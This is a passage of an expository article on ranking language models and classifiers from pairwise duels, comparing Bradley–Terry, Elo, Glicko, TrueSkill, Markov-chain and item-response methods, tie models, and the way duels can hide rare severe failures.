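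| | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duels on raw scores | −0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Duels on rounded scores | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The raw duels ranked XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, first with a strength of 0.264, although its accuracy of 0.754 was the lowest of the nine classifiers. The two most accurate classifiers had strengths of only about 0.08. XGBoost's outputs were all 0 or 1, so whenever it was right, no other classifier's output could be closer to the true label. Its fitted strength gives it a 76% chance of beating either of the two most accurate classifiers, which is almost equal to its accuracy.

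Rounding made the classifiers' outputs comparable and turned 88% of the duels into ties. If every comparison had used all 63,812 comments, the ranking should have matched the ranking by accuracy exactly. Sampling probably explains the gap between 0.93 and 1, since only about 28 of the 237 duels per pair would have had a winner.

A further test on Jigsaw added a rounded copy of each classifier, making 18 competitors. Rounding loses information, so a good measure should rank the originals above the copies. Levtsov and Ustalov scored each measure by average precision, which is 1 if all the originals come first and about 0.33 if they all come last. AUROC scored 0.90, while duels scored 0.33 to 0.34.

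For example, rounding the outputs of the contest's winning classifier lowered its AUROC from 0.954 to 0.813 but raised its duel strength from 0.015 to 0.104. Based on these strengths, the rounded copy should beat the original in 87% of duels. XGBoost and its rounded copy had nearly equal strengths because rounding left the outputs unchanged.

Levtsov and Ustalov write that the copies also fell when ranked by mean absolute error, the average distance between score and label. But the scores in their appendix suggest that most of the copies rose. This may be because absolute error rewards overconfidence even without duels. If a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic, a score of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a score of 1 has an expected error of 0.30.

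Averaging the squared error corrects this, giving 0.21 for the honest score and 0.30 for the bare 1. Duel results don't change, because the score that is closer by one measure is also closer by the other, so the bare 1 still wins 70% of the time. An evaluator who wants to reward honest probabilities therefore has to average a suitable error, since using that error to judge duels doesn't give the same result. For duels, Levtsov and Ustalov recommend comparing only models whose scores have similar ranges.

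Their SST-5 results are harder to use because the text and appendix contradict each other. According to the text, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, ranked first in duels because its raw scores were extreme, and rounding the scores brought duels, accuracy and F1 into agreement. In the appendix, the support vector machine ranks fifth of eight on raw scores and first by a wide margin on rounded ones. The published correlations between duels and accuracy match the appendix, at 0.90 on raw scores and 0.69 on rounded ones. Swapping the "raw" and "rounded" labels would make the numbers support the text's argument, but the paper doesn't establish whether they were mislabeled.

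The researchers had no correct answers for the Jigsaw test comments, so they used the majority vote of the nine classifiers instead. "Accuracy" on this dataset therefore means agreement with the majority. Four of the nine classifiers are variants of XLM-RoBERTa, so a method as different as XGBoost may look worse than it is. Still, the effect of XGBoost's 0-or-1 outputs doesn't depend much on these labels, because such outputs would win most duels under any labels that XGBoost usually matched.

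One simulation in the study is weak evidence. Three models gave random yes-or-no answers 1,000 times, and one of them came out ahead in the duels while accuracy, F1 and AUROC were all about 0.5. One random model will nearly always come out ahead by luck. The reported rank correlation of −0.5 also means little, because with three models and no ties it could only have been −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

Apart from LLaMA and Llama 2 in CEval, the systems in the study also predate modern language models. Visitors to Arena compare two texts and never see a confidence score, so XGBoost's advantage has no direct counterpart there. The warning applies when a program runs the duels on numerical outputs.

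### Narrow wins and wide wins

A duel records who won but not by how much. Suppose two systems, A and B, answer the same ten questions, and each answer gets a quality score between 0 and 1. A scores 0.81 on nine questions and 0 on the tenth. B scores 0.80 on all ten. A wins the duels 9–1, which is a lead of 382 points on the Elo scale. But A's mean score is 0.73, lower than B's 0.80, because A's nine wins have a combined margin of 0.09 and its one loss has a margin of 0.80.

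*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) explains how each method ranks two systems. The mean favours the one with the higher average score, and the median favours the one with the higher middle score. Bradley–Terry favours A if the median of the per-question differences A − B is above zero. In the example, the median difference is +0.01, so A wins, and it would still win if the zero on the tenth question were −1,000.

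Comparing two systems question by question can reveal differences that their separate averages hide. Suppose A scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on five questions, and B scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 10. Their means and medians are identical, but B did better on four of the five. Whether that makes B better depends on what the scores mean. If a point always has the same value, B's large loss on the last question cancels its four small gains. If the scores are reliable only for ranking answers, B's 4–1 record is the more trustworthy evidence.

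Peyrard and colleagues tested how often the choice matters by reanalysing 296 evaluations of systems for summarisation, translation, image captioning and dialogue. Each evaluation scored a set of systems with one of 18 automatic metrics. The researchers ranked each set by mean, by median and by Bradley–Terry.

| Methods compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Different winner | Different top three |
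|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |

The changes affected only nine per cent of pairs, but they often involved the top of the list, where the systems may be close together. The winner changed in two evaluations out of five. With larger test sets, the disagreement between Bradley–Terry and the mean fell only to about 10%, so chance can't explain all of it. The metric BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, produced some of the largest disagreements, while newer metrics such as BERTScore produced fewer. Dialogue and image captioning showed more disagreement than translation and summarisation, though the dialogue data had only 60 test items and four or five systems per dataset.

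Peyrard and colleagues (2021) recommend replacing the mean with Bradley–Terry. In their 2,880 simulated evaluations, where the true strengths were known, the mean did badly when the data contained outliers, the median did badly when the test set mixed several types of question, and Bradley–Terry remained reliable in both cases. Others have followed the recommendation, including *AugAbEx* (2025), a study of legal summarisation that uses Bradley–Terry to compare two sets of summaries.

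The simulated outliers, however, came from shuffling scores among the systems at random, so they were pure measurement error. The simulation is good evidence that duels resist faulty scores, but it doesn't show whether a ranking should disregard real, severe failures on one question in ten.

Once scores are graded, other competitors can also affect how duels rank two systems. If A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three questions and B scores 2, 3 and 1, B wins 2–1. Add a system C with scores of 3, 1 and 2, which beats B 2–1 and loses to A 2–1, and all three tie with one win each. Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but found no such cases in their real data when they used more than ten test items. Ranking by mean score avoids the problem because each mean uses only a system's own scores.

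Reducing scores to wins discards the size of the gap between them. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) argues that how much this matters depends on whether the scores should be treated as measurements. If a judge can reliably tell which answer is better but can't say consistently whether it deserves 0.81 or 0.86, the size of the gap is mostly noise and little is lost. If the scores are in units that someone cares about, such as money, minutes or injuries, the reduction loses real information. Sood therefore considers win rates insufficient on their own for safety thresholds or cost–benefit calculations.

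Human votes raise the same problem when people want different things. Suppose that six of ten users slightly prefer short answers, while the other four can't use them at all. Short answers win the vote 6–4 even if long ones would benefit users more overall. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that when preferences depend on a context the ranking model doesn't observe, and all pairs are equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry ranks by Borda score, which is an option's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. Ranking by Borda score can differ from ranking by average benefit.

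### Rare but severe errors

Duels don't record how much better one answer is than another, which matters most for a system that is usually slightly better and occasionally terrible. If a model's answers change on 5% of the test questions, its overall win rate against any opponent can fall by at most five percentage points, however bad the new answers are. Its average score can fall by any amount unless the scoring scale has a minimum.

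Levtsov and Ustalov tested this on CEval. With the original outputs, duels and absolute metrics largely agreed. Duels ranked the systems in the same order as chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences, except that Llama 2 and a system called MICE swapped places. They then added corrupted copies of all six systems, appending long random strings to 5% of each copy's outputs. Judging by the change in the averages, the strings must have been thousands of characters long.

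MICE's average edit distance, the number of character changes needed to reach the reference text, was 230 for the original and 384 for the corrupted copy. By this measure the original ranked second of twelve and the copy eighth, while in the duels they ranked fourth and sixth. The chrF score also changed little, falling from 73.7 to 72.2, so an absolute metric can be insensitive to rare failures too.

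In a similar test on Jigsaw, they pushed a classifier's score all the way to 0 or 1 whenever it made a mistake and left its correct answers alone. The contest winner's AUROC dropped from 0.954 to 0.638. Its duel strength only fell from 0.042 to 0.034, because the wrong answers had already lost most of their duels, so making them more wrong changed few results. F1 didn't change, since the yes-or-no decisions were the same. On the scale where 1 means that every original ranks above every altered copy, AUROC scored 0.94 and duels scored between 0.59 and 0.66.

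There are good reasons to ignore such errors. A wrong setting that adds gibberish to one answer in twenty may take a developer five minutes to fix, and the other nineteen answers are better evidence of what the model can do. An average can place that model near the bottom of the list, where people are likely to overlook it. Levtsov and Ustalov consider the ability to still identify such promising models a strength of duels. The metric may also be wrong, as when it gives zero to a correct answer in an unexpected format.

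But the same insensitivity can hide a dangerous model. Suppose that A writes discharge notes for hospital patients a little more clearly than B in 99 cases out of 100, and in the hundredth it gives ten times the correct dose of a drug. If the judge catches the overdose, A still wins 99–1, a lead of almost 800 Elo points. Let *f* be the share of cases in which A fails, *L* the loss in each of them, and *g* A's gain in every other case. On average, B is the better choice whenever

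$$f L > (1 - f)\, g$$

With a failure rate *f* of 1%, B is better if an overdose is more than 99 times as bad as a slightly less clear note, which it surely is, but the duel result depends only on *f*.

Peyrard and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that if a few hard cases matter more than the many easy ones, the test set is unrepresentative and should contain more of the hard cases. This works when an evaluator knows in advance which cases are critical, but it is less convincing when failures are unpredictable, or when severe cases are rare in the test set because they are rare in life. Tests of a fire alarm should include many ordinary days, because false alarms matter, but a missed fire should count for more than a false alarm. Weighting the duels by their stakes would help, but the evaluator would have to supply the magnitudes that the duels left out.

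Averaging scores doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because on a scale from 0 to 1 a fatal answer can lose no more than one point, the same as harmless nonsense. Plain accuracy has the same defect. De Silva and colleagues used expert estimates of the money saved by responding correctly to each fault-detection rule, and added up the savings for every question a model got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first, with $3.13–4.82 million. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with $3.04–4.74 million, although it had answered more questions correctly (77.8% against 75.9%). The ranges overlap so much that the difference may not be real, but the method assigns different values to answers that accuracy and duels count equally.

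Levtsov and Ustalov end their paper with a flowchart for choosing between duels and absolute metrics. They recommend duels when quality is hard to define, as in text generation, or when scores vary widely and no model is especially confident. They recommend absolute metrics when the measure is clear, when scores are relatively consistent, or when some models are much more confident than others. The Jigsaw results solidly support the advice about confidence. But the flowchart doesn't account for how much harm an error could do. Elsewhere the paper advises filtering out extreme failures or using several metrics. For a system that could hurt someone, filtering would remove the cases a buyer most needs to see. Publishing a separate count of severe failures beside the ranking would keep them visible.

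## How do Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and other rating methods compare?

A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the duels at once, while Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill update each competitor's rating as results arrive. Updating suits chess players, who improve and decline over the years. Language models don't change between releases, and they can play many games at once, as Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* points out. The order of their duels therefore contains no useful information, but it can still affect their Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill ratings.

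### Elo

Arpad Elo developed his system for chess in 1959, and the world chess federation adopted it in 1970. After a duel between A and B, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A) \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

$S_A$ is A's result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), and $E_A$ is A's expected result given the two ratings. *K* sets how far one duel can move a rating. Chess commonly uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

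Elo predicts each result from the Bradley–Terry curve, then moves the ratings a small step towards values that would make that result more likely. At the best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths, a competitor's updates over all its duels would add up to zero. Elo ratings never settle there because *K*, which sets the size of the step, doesn't shrink as more duels are played.

Suppose A and B both start at an Elo rating of 1000 with *K* = 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. B's expected score in the second game is then 0.454, so its win earns 17.5 points instead of 16. The final ratings are 998.5 for A and 1001.5 for B. If B wins first, A finishes 3 points ahead. Bradley–Terry gives them equal ratings in either order.

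A three-point difference hardly matters, but the same mechanism causes larger errors over a long series. If A beats B 55% of the time, its true rating lead is 35 points. After 1,000 duels, counting wins would pick the wrong model in about one in 1,000 such series, while Elo with *K* = 32 would pick it in about one in three. At *K* = 32, a duel loses half its influence after about seven more between the same two models, so the final rating gap mostly reflects the last few dozen results and has a standard deviation of about 76 points. With *K* = 4, the standard deviation is about 26 points and the error rate is about one in eleven.

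In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 duels between two models and shuffled them to test how order affects Elo ratings. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the time. When the win rate was near 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a higher *K* made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders largely removed the instability.

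A very small *K* causes a different error. In one simulation, A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. A should finish about 7 points above B, but with *K* = 1, the average over 100 match orders put B 20 points above A. B gained points by beating C, while A could gain only as B's rising rating made wins over B worth more points, and the steps were too small for A to catch up in time. With *K* = 16, A finished 7 points ahead. The ratings at *K* = 1 hadn't converged. Boubdir and colleagues present such cases as failures of transitivity, but the simulated preferences contained no cycle.

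Human votes gave similar results. On answers to 400 prompts, annotators preferred the language model Flan-T5-XXL to the smaller Flan-T5-XL by 64% to 36%, and every setting ranked that pair correctly. They preferred Dolly-v2-7b to Dolly-v2-12b by only 51% to 49%, and a single order of the duels could reverse the ranking. Boubdir and colleagues recommend at least 100 reorderings, with a small *K* for close models and a larger one for clear gaps. The advice about *K* is hard to follow because evaluators usually run the duels to find out how close the models are.

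Daynauth and colleagues argue that averaging Elo ratings over many orders of the duels isn't enough to make the ranking stable. They ran Elo twice on the same 2,858 duels, averaging over 10,000 orders each time, and two models swapped places between the runs. But the averaging error after 10,000 orders should be only about half a point per model, so the two models probably had almost identical ratings. In that case, no method had good grounds for ranking one above the other.

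Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings often agree closely. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 1,571 votes by clinicians on 12 language models, with the Elo *K* of 4 that Chatbot Arena had used, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.95. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also started with Elo and added Bradley–Terry because Elo depends on the order of the duels. An evaluator who already has all the votes gains little from Elo, because a Bradley–Terry fit does not depend on their order, and averaging Elo ratings over many orders is a slow way to remove that dependence.

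### Glicko and the rating deviation

Elo treats a rating based on ten games as no less precise than one based on a thousand. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this Elo's fundamental weakness. His Glicko system, invented in the mid-1990s, adds a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard error of a player's rating. A player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 probably has a true strength between about 1400 and 1600.

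Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, sets out the formulas. For a player with rating *r* who plays a batch of games, with results $s_j$ against opponents rated $r_j$,

$$r' = r + q\,RD'^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)\,(s_j - E_j) \qquad RD' = \left( \frac{1}{RD^2} + \frac{1}{d^2} \right)^{-1/2}$$

$$E_j = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(RD_j)(r - r_j)/400}} \qquad g(RD) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD^2/\pi^2}}$$

where $q = \ln 10/400$ and $1/d^2 = q^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)^2 E_j (1 - E_j)$ measures how much information the games supply. The factor *g* shrinks the effect of a game when the opponent's own rating is doubtful.

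Suppose a newcomer rated 1500 with an RD of 350 beats an established model rated 1500 with an RD of 50. The newcomer's rating rises to 1675 and its RD falls to 248. The established model loses only 5 points, because its own rating was already well supported and the newcomer's was very uncertain.

Glicko adjusts a model's rating by smaller amounts as the model plays more games. Against evenly matched opponents with well-known ratings, the rating deviation (RD) after *n* games is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$, or 11 points after 1,000 games. One more game then moves the rating about as much as it would under Elo with a *K* of 0.7. Early and late duels therefore count about equally, and their order matters much less than under Elo. For human players, Glicko also raises the RD between rating periods, because an old rating is a less reliable measure of present strength. Evaluators of frozen models can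 skip this increase.

Glicko treats all games within one period as simultaneous and uses the opponents' ratings from before the period. If a whole file of votes is processed as one period and all models start with the same rating, Glicko treats every opponent as equally strong and ranks the models in almost the same order as their raw win rates. Glicko-Boost, which Glickman entered in a chess prediction contest, reduces this problem with a second pass that rates each player again using the opponents' updated ratings. In his example, a player who did badly fell from 2255 to 2051 on the first pass, but only to 2075 on the second, because some of the opponents had turned out to be stronger than their old ratings.

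### TrueSkill and the belief about skill

Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players on its Xbox Live service, where games may involve several teams. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel represent the estimate of a player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3. In each game, the player's performance varies around their true skill with a standard deviation β of 25/6. The better performance wins unless the two differ by less than a set margin, in which case the game is a draw.

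After a game, Bayes' rule gives a new belief about each player. The exact result isn't a bell curve, so TrueSkill replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance. For two players and no draws, the winner's update is

$$\mu_w' = \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v(t) \qquad \sigma_w'^2 = \sigma_w^2 \left[ 1 - \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c^2}\,v(t)\,(v(t) + t) \right]$$

with $c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$ and $t = (\mu_w - \mu_l)/c$. The function $v(t)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at *t* divided by the area to its left, so it is large when the result is a surprise. The loser's mean falls by $\sigma_l^2 v(t)/c$. When one new player beats another, their means become 29.2 and 20.8, and both deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2.

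Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ, a level that the player's skill almost certainly exceeds. A new player starts at 0 and needs many games to reach a high rank. A leaderboard of language models that used this rule would rarely rank a new model first through luck, but it would also rank an excellent new model too low until it had received enough votes.

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the test version of Halo 2. In one-against-one games, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. When each system predicted the games that the other rated as most evenly matched, Elo was wrong 40.6% of the time and TrueSkill 30.8%. TrueSkill also seemed to need fewer games to find a player's level, though the evidence came from two players. The last two advantages are useful for matchmaking, but the 0.8-point difference in the first comparison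 is probably more relevant to ranking from a finished set of votes.

### What the translation contests tried

The organisers of the WMT translation contests faced the same choice of method a decade before Chatbot Arena. One remedy for the luck of drawing weak opponents, which the contest used in 2013, was a score called expected wins. It takes a system's win rate against each opponent separately and averages the results:

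$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}}$$

Ninety duels with a weak system then carry the same weight as ten with a strong one. The method works when every pair has met, as in a contest with a fixed list of entrants, but fails when pairs are missing. In the earlier example of four models in a chain, where A beat B 200–100, B beat C 20–10 and C beat D 240–60, averaging over the opponents each model met gives C 57% and B 50%. C ranks higher, although B beat it two to one, because C's other opponent was D, the weakest of the four.

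In *Models of Translation Competitions*, Hopkins and May (2013) complained that the focus on ranking had produced many different rankings but little insight into which ones to trust. They supplied the first framework for comparing ranking methods empirically and tried it on WMT data. Their own model gave each system an average quality, let individual translations vary around it, and produced a tie when two translations were close in quality.

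Sakaguchi and colleagues then adapted TrueSkill, which is based on similar assumptions. It predicted human judgments better than the rival models and needed fewer judgments, because the organisers could use its current estimates to choose which systems to compare next. Comparisons between equally strong systems are the hardest to predict, so their results are the most informative. WMT adopted TrueSkill for its official ranking in 2014. Arena similarly gives extra duels to new models, whose strengths are the least certain.

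### Random walks towards winners

Another family of methods, based on Markov chains, scores each model by the long-run share of time a random walk spends there. The walk starts at any model. Each step picks one of the current model's duels at random and moves to the winner with probability *p* or to the loser with probability 1 − *p*. If the current model is the one chosen, the walk stays where it is. A win over a strong model is worth more than a win over a weak one because the walk visits strong models more often. Daynauth and colleagues used this method with *p* = 0.8.

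On the four-model chain, the walk spends 41% of its time at A, 30% at B, 20% at C and 9% at D, which is the Bradley–Terry order. But this version has a serious flaw when some models have fought many more duels than others, because it favors those models. If *p* were 0.5, the verdicts would have no effect, and each model's share would be exactly proportional to its number of duels. Raising *p* to 0.8 makes the verdicts count but doesn't remove the advantage of fighting more duels.

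Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah proposed in 2012, avoids this by using win rates instead of counts. From model *i*, the walk moves to model *j* with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{w_{ji}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. The constant *d* is the same for all models and at least as large as the greatest number of opponents that any of them has. If the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the time shares are proportional to the Bradley–Terry strengths. The reason is that the flow from *i* to *j*, which is proportional to $p_i \cdot p_j/(p_i + p_j)$, equals the flow back. On the four-model chain, the shares come out in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 0.25, the same strengths that Bradley–Terry gave. With real, noisy votes the two methods differ somewhat, because Rank Centrality gives a win rate from ten duels the same weight as one from a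 thousand.

### Questions as opponents

The same mathematics can rank models that never meet. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats each test question as an opponent. A model wins by answering correctly, and the question wins if the model gets it wrong. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that model *i* answers question *q* correctly is

$$P(i \text{ answers } q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_q)}}$$

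where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_q$ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry curve with difficulty in place of the opponent's strength.

If all models answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them by accuracy, just as Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins when every pair meets equally often. Extended versions of the Rasch model add a slope for each question, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Correct answers to questions with steeper slopes then count for more, so the ranking can differ from the order by accuracy.

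The method is most useful when models were tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, treats whole benchmarks as the opponents. It uses published scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It can then place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if no single benchmark is informative about both, provided that other models link the benchmarks.

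### A test on two sets of votes

Daynauth and colleagues compared four methods on two collections of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 duels between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 duels per model. The SLAM set, from a controlled study of domain-specific questions, had 2,858 duels between 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

The study measured how well each method preserved transitivity and predicted the results of held-out duels. For transitivity, it looked for triples in which *i* beat *j* in most of their duels and *j* beat *k* in most of theirs, then checked whether the final ranking had the order *i*, *j*, *k*. For prediction, it fitted each method to 75% of the duels and computed an F1 score on the rest.

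| | Triples preserved, Arena | Triples preserved, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On Arena, then, Bradley–Terry was best at preserving triples and Elo was best at prediction. The two tests can favor different methods because the triples depend only on the order of the models, while the F1 score depends on the size of the predicted gaps. A method can order the models well and still exaggerate how often the better one wins. The triple test also weights all pairs equally, whether they met ten times or a thousand.

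The triple count also has weaknesses. As described, it checks only two of the three majorities, so it includes circles. Three models in a circle contribute three triples, and a ranking can preserve at most one of them. The SLAM percentages all fit a total of 120 triples. If that is the total, Bradley–Terry leads Elo there by only five triples. Its nine-point lead on Arena is more convincing.

The prediction test is harder to defend. F1 normally measures whether yes-or-no predictions are right, but here it compares the number of wins a method expected with the number that occurred. If the overlap between the two numbers means the smaller one, as seems natural, the score is

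$$F_1 = \frac{2 \min(E, A)}{E + A}$$

where *E* is the expected number of wins and *A* the actual number. Suppose that a model wins 60 of 100 held-out duels against some opponent. A method that expected 45 wins named the wrong winner, yet it scores 0.86. A method that expected 85 named the right winner and scores 0.83. The measure is also lopsided. If a weak model was expected to win 20 duels out of 100 and won 10, its score is 0.67, while its opponent, with the same ten-win error, scores 0.94. The published scores show this tilt: Elo's were mostly between 0.92 and 0.96 for the highest-ranked models, and between 0.73 and 0.87 for the lowest.

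Bradley–Terry's low score on Arena is also puzzling because a Bradley–Terry fit makes each competitor's expected wins equal its actual wins on the data it was fitted to. On a random quarter of the same votes, the totals should still nearly match. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the low score to Bradley–Terry overestimating strong models, above all GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses and scored 0.82 under Bradley–Terry against 0.95 under Elo. They call this the "rare events" problem of logistic regression, but 3,979 losses are not rare. One possible explanation is that the fit left out ties while the test counted them as duels that someone could have won, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

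A fairer test would treat ties the same way for every method, choose settings such as *K* on separate data, and score the probability each method assigned to each held-out result. Averaging −ln(probability) would penalise a method for naming the wrong winner and for being too confident about the right one. Until someone runs that test on these votes, 0.90 against 0.82 is weak evidence that Elo predicts better.

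Daynauth and colleagues don't recommend Elo, despite its score, because its results changed a lot depending on *K*. They recommend Bradley–Terry, which has nothing to tune, for small datasets and for large ones with an even schedule. For large, uneven datasets they prefer Glicko, arguing that Bradley–Terry can rank a new model too high after a few lucky wins.

The advice against Elo is sound for frozen models. The SLAM scores suggest that the choice of method matters little on an even schedule. The case for Glicko on uneven data is weaker. Glicko preserved far fewer Arena triples than Bradley–Terry, and its order was closer to raw win rates (a Spearman's rho of 0.89) than to the Bradley–Terry order (0.81), as one would expect if all the votes were processed in one batch. Newcomers can rank too high by luck when they have had too few duels. Bradley–Terry can handle this with a few invented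 results, a minimum number of votes and a published margin of error, and it still corrects for the strength of opponents, which an uneven schedule requires.

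## How are ties, similar models and unreliable voters modelled?

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, but roughly a fifth of Arena's votes are ties. It also treats all voters alike and assumes that each language model is equally strong on every prompt. Statisticians have relaxed each of these assumptions while keeping the core of the formula, usually by adding parameters, which requires more votes for estimation.

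### Half wins and dropped ties

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) removes the "both bad" votes from the Arena data and counts each remaining tie in the usual way, as half a win for each model. Zhao and colleagues give ties the same weight on SciArena by entering every vote twice and splitting the tied entries evenly between the two models. A margin of error computed from the doubled data without correcting for the copies will be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

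Other evaluators discard ties. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French platform Compar:IA, fits Bradley–Terry only to duels with a winner. It does so both with and without terms for how the answers are presented.

Neither deleting ties nor counting them as half wins adds a parameter to the model, but the choice between them can change the rating gaps a great deal. If A beats B 15–5 and ties the other 80 duels, deleting the ties gives A three-to-one odds, or a lead of 191 Elo points. Counting them as half wins gives A a 55–45 record and a lead of 35 points. The larger lead measures how often A wins when voters see a difference, while the smaller one also reflects how rarely they see one. Readers need to know which treatment a leaderboard used to interpret its points.

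### Giving ties their own probability

Two older models predict ties directly. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a judge can't tell two answers apart if the difference in their perceived quality is below a threshold. A parameter κ, which is at least 1, sets the threshold:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \kappa p_j} \qquad P(j \text{ beats } i) = \frac{p_j}{\kappa p_i + p_j}$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model, from 1970, adds a term for ties to the denominator instead:

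$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1, and ν is 0.5. The tie term is 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71, so the denominator is 3.71. The stronger model wins 54% of duels, loses 27% and ties 19%. A Rao–Kupper model with κ = 1.5 has the same 20% tie rate between equal competitors, but differs slightly here:

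| Strengths 2 and 1 | Win | Loss | Tie | Estimated ratio, ties as half wins | Estimated ratio, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 54% | 27% | 19% | 1.74 | 2.00 |
| Rao–Kupper, κ = 1.5 | 57% | 25% | 18% | 1.95 | 2.29 |

The last two columns show what an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would estimate from many such duels. If the Davidson model is right, dropping ties recovers the true ratio, while counting each tie as half a win understates it.

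*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls counting a tie as half a win for each model a heuristic, and considers a model with explicit ties more natural. But the heuristic has a good justification when only the order of the models matters. In Davidson's likelihood, a win by model $i$ contributes a factor of $p_i$, and a tie with model $j$ contributes $\sqrt{p_i p_j}$, which gives each strength an exponent of one half. For a given schedule and number of ties, the fitted strengths therefore depend only on each model's points, with a tie worth half a win. When every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model and the half-win heuristic must produce the same order.

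Either tie model adds only one parameter, which a few hundred duels can estimate reasonably well. It also makes the leaderboard a little harder to read, because readers need the tie parameter as well as the gap in points to work out the chance of winning.

In both models, ties are most common between competitors of similar strength. However, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that a prompt's difficulty and subjectivity predict ties better than the closeness of the two ratings does. This is plausible, since a weak language model and a strong one will both name the capital of France correctly. Across four rating systems and three datasets, skipping the rating update after a tie raised prediction accuracy by a relative 1–3%, even though the test still included ties. The gain is small, but it suggests that a tie is poor evidence that two language models are equally good.

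### A test on 1.4 million Arena votes

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested these models on 1,374,996 Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. The data covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs that had met. A single tie parameter fitted badly, so they let it vary from pair to pair. Estimating 3,455 separate parameters would have invited overfitting, so they built each pair's parameter from a smaller set of numbers:

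$$\ln \nu_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i$$

Here $g_i$ is a short list of numbers fitted for chatbot *i*, and $\phi_i$ is a list of the same length fixed in advance from cosine waves. The researchers varied the length of the lists up to 20. They measured error as the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of results per pair, giving more weight to pairs that met often. For the Rao–Kupper version, the errors were:

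| Tie parameters | Total parameters | Error on ties, fitted data | Error on ties, held-out data | Error on all results, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 52.8 |
| 10 per chatbot | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| 20 per chatbot | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 53.0 |

Using ten numbers to describe each chatbot roughly halved the error on held-out ties. Using twenty fitted the original data even better but overfitted, and the entire gain disappeared on the held-out data. The held-out tenth probably consisted of whole pairs rather than votes, because Ameli and colleagues count pairs as their data points. If so, the test measures how well each statistical model predicts pairings that were not used to fit it.

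Ameli and colleagues report that their method reduced errors on ties "by two orders of magnitude". That figure seems to describe the error in each chatbot's overall share of ties in the fitted data, where a close match is partly a result of having 20 adjustable parameters per chatbot. Predictions of single votes improved much less. Even the largest model, with 3,225 parameters, raised the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the actual result only from 36.4% to 36.6%.

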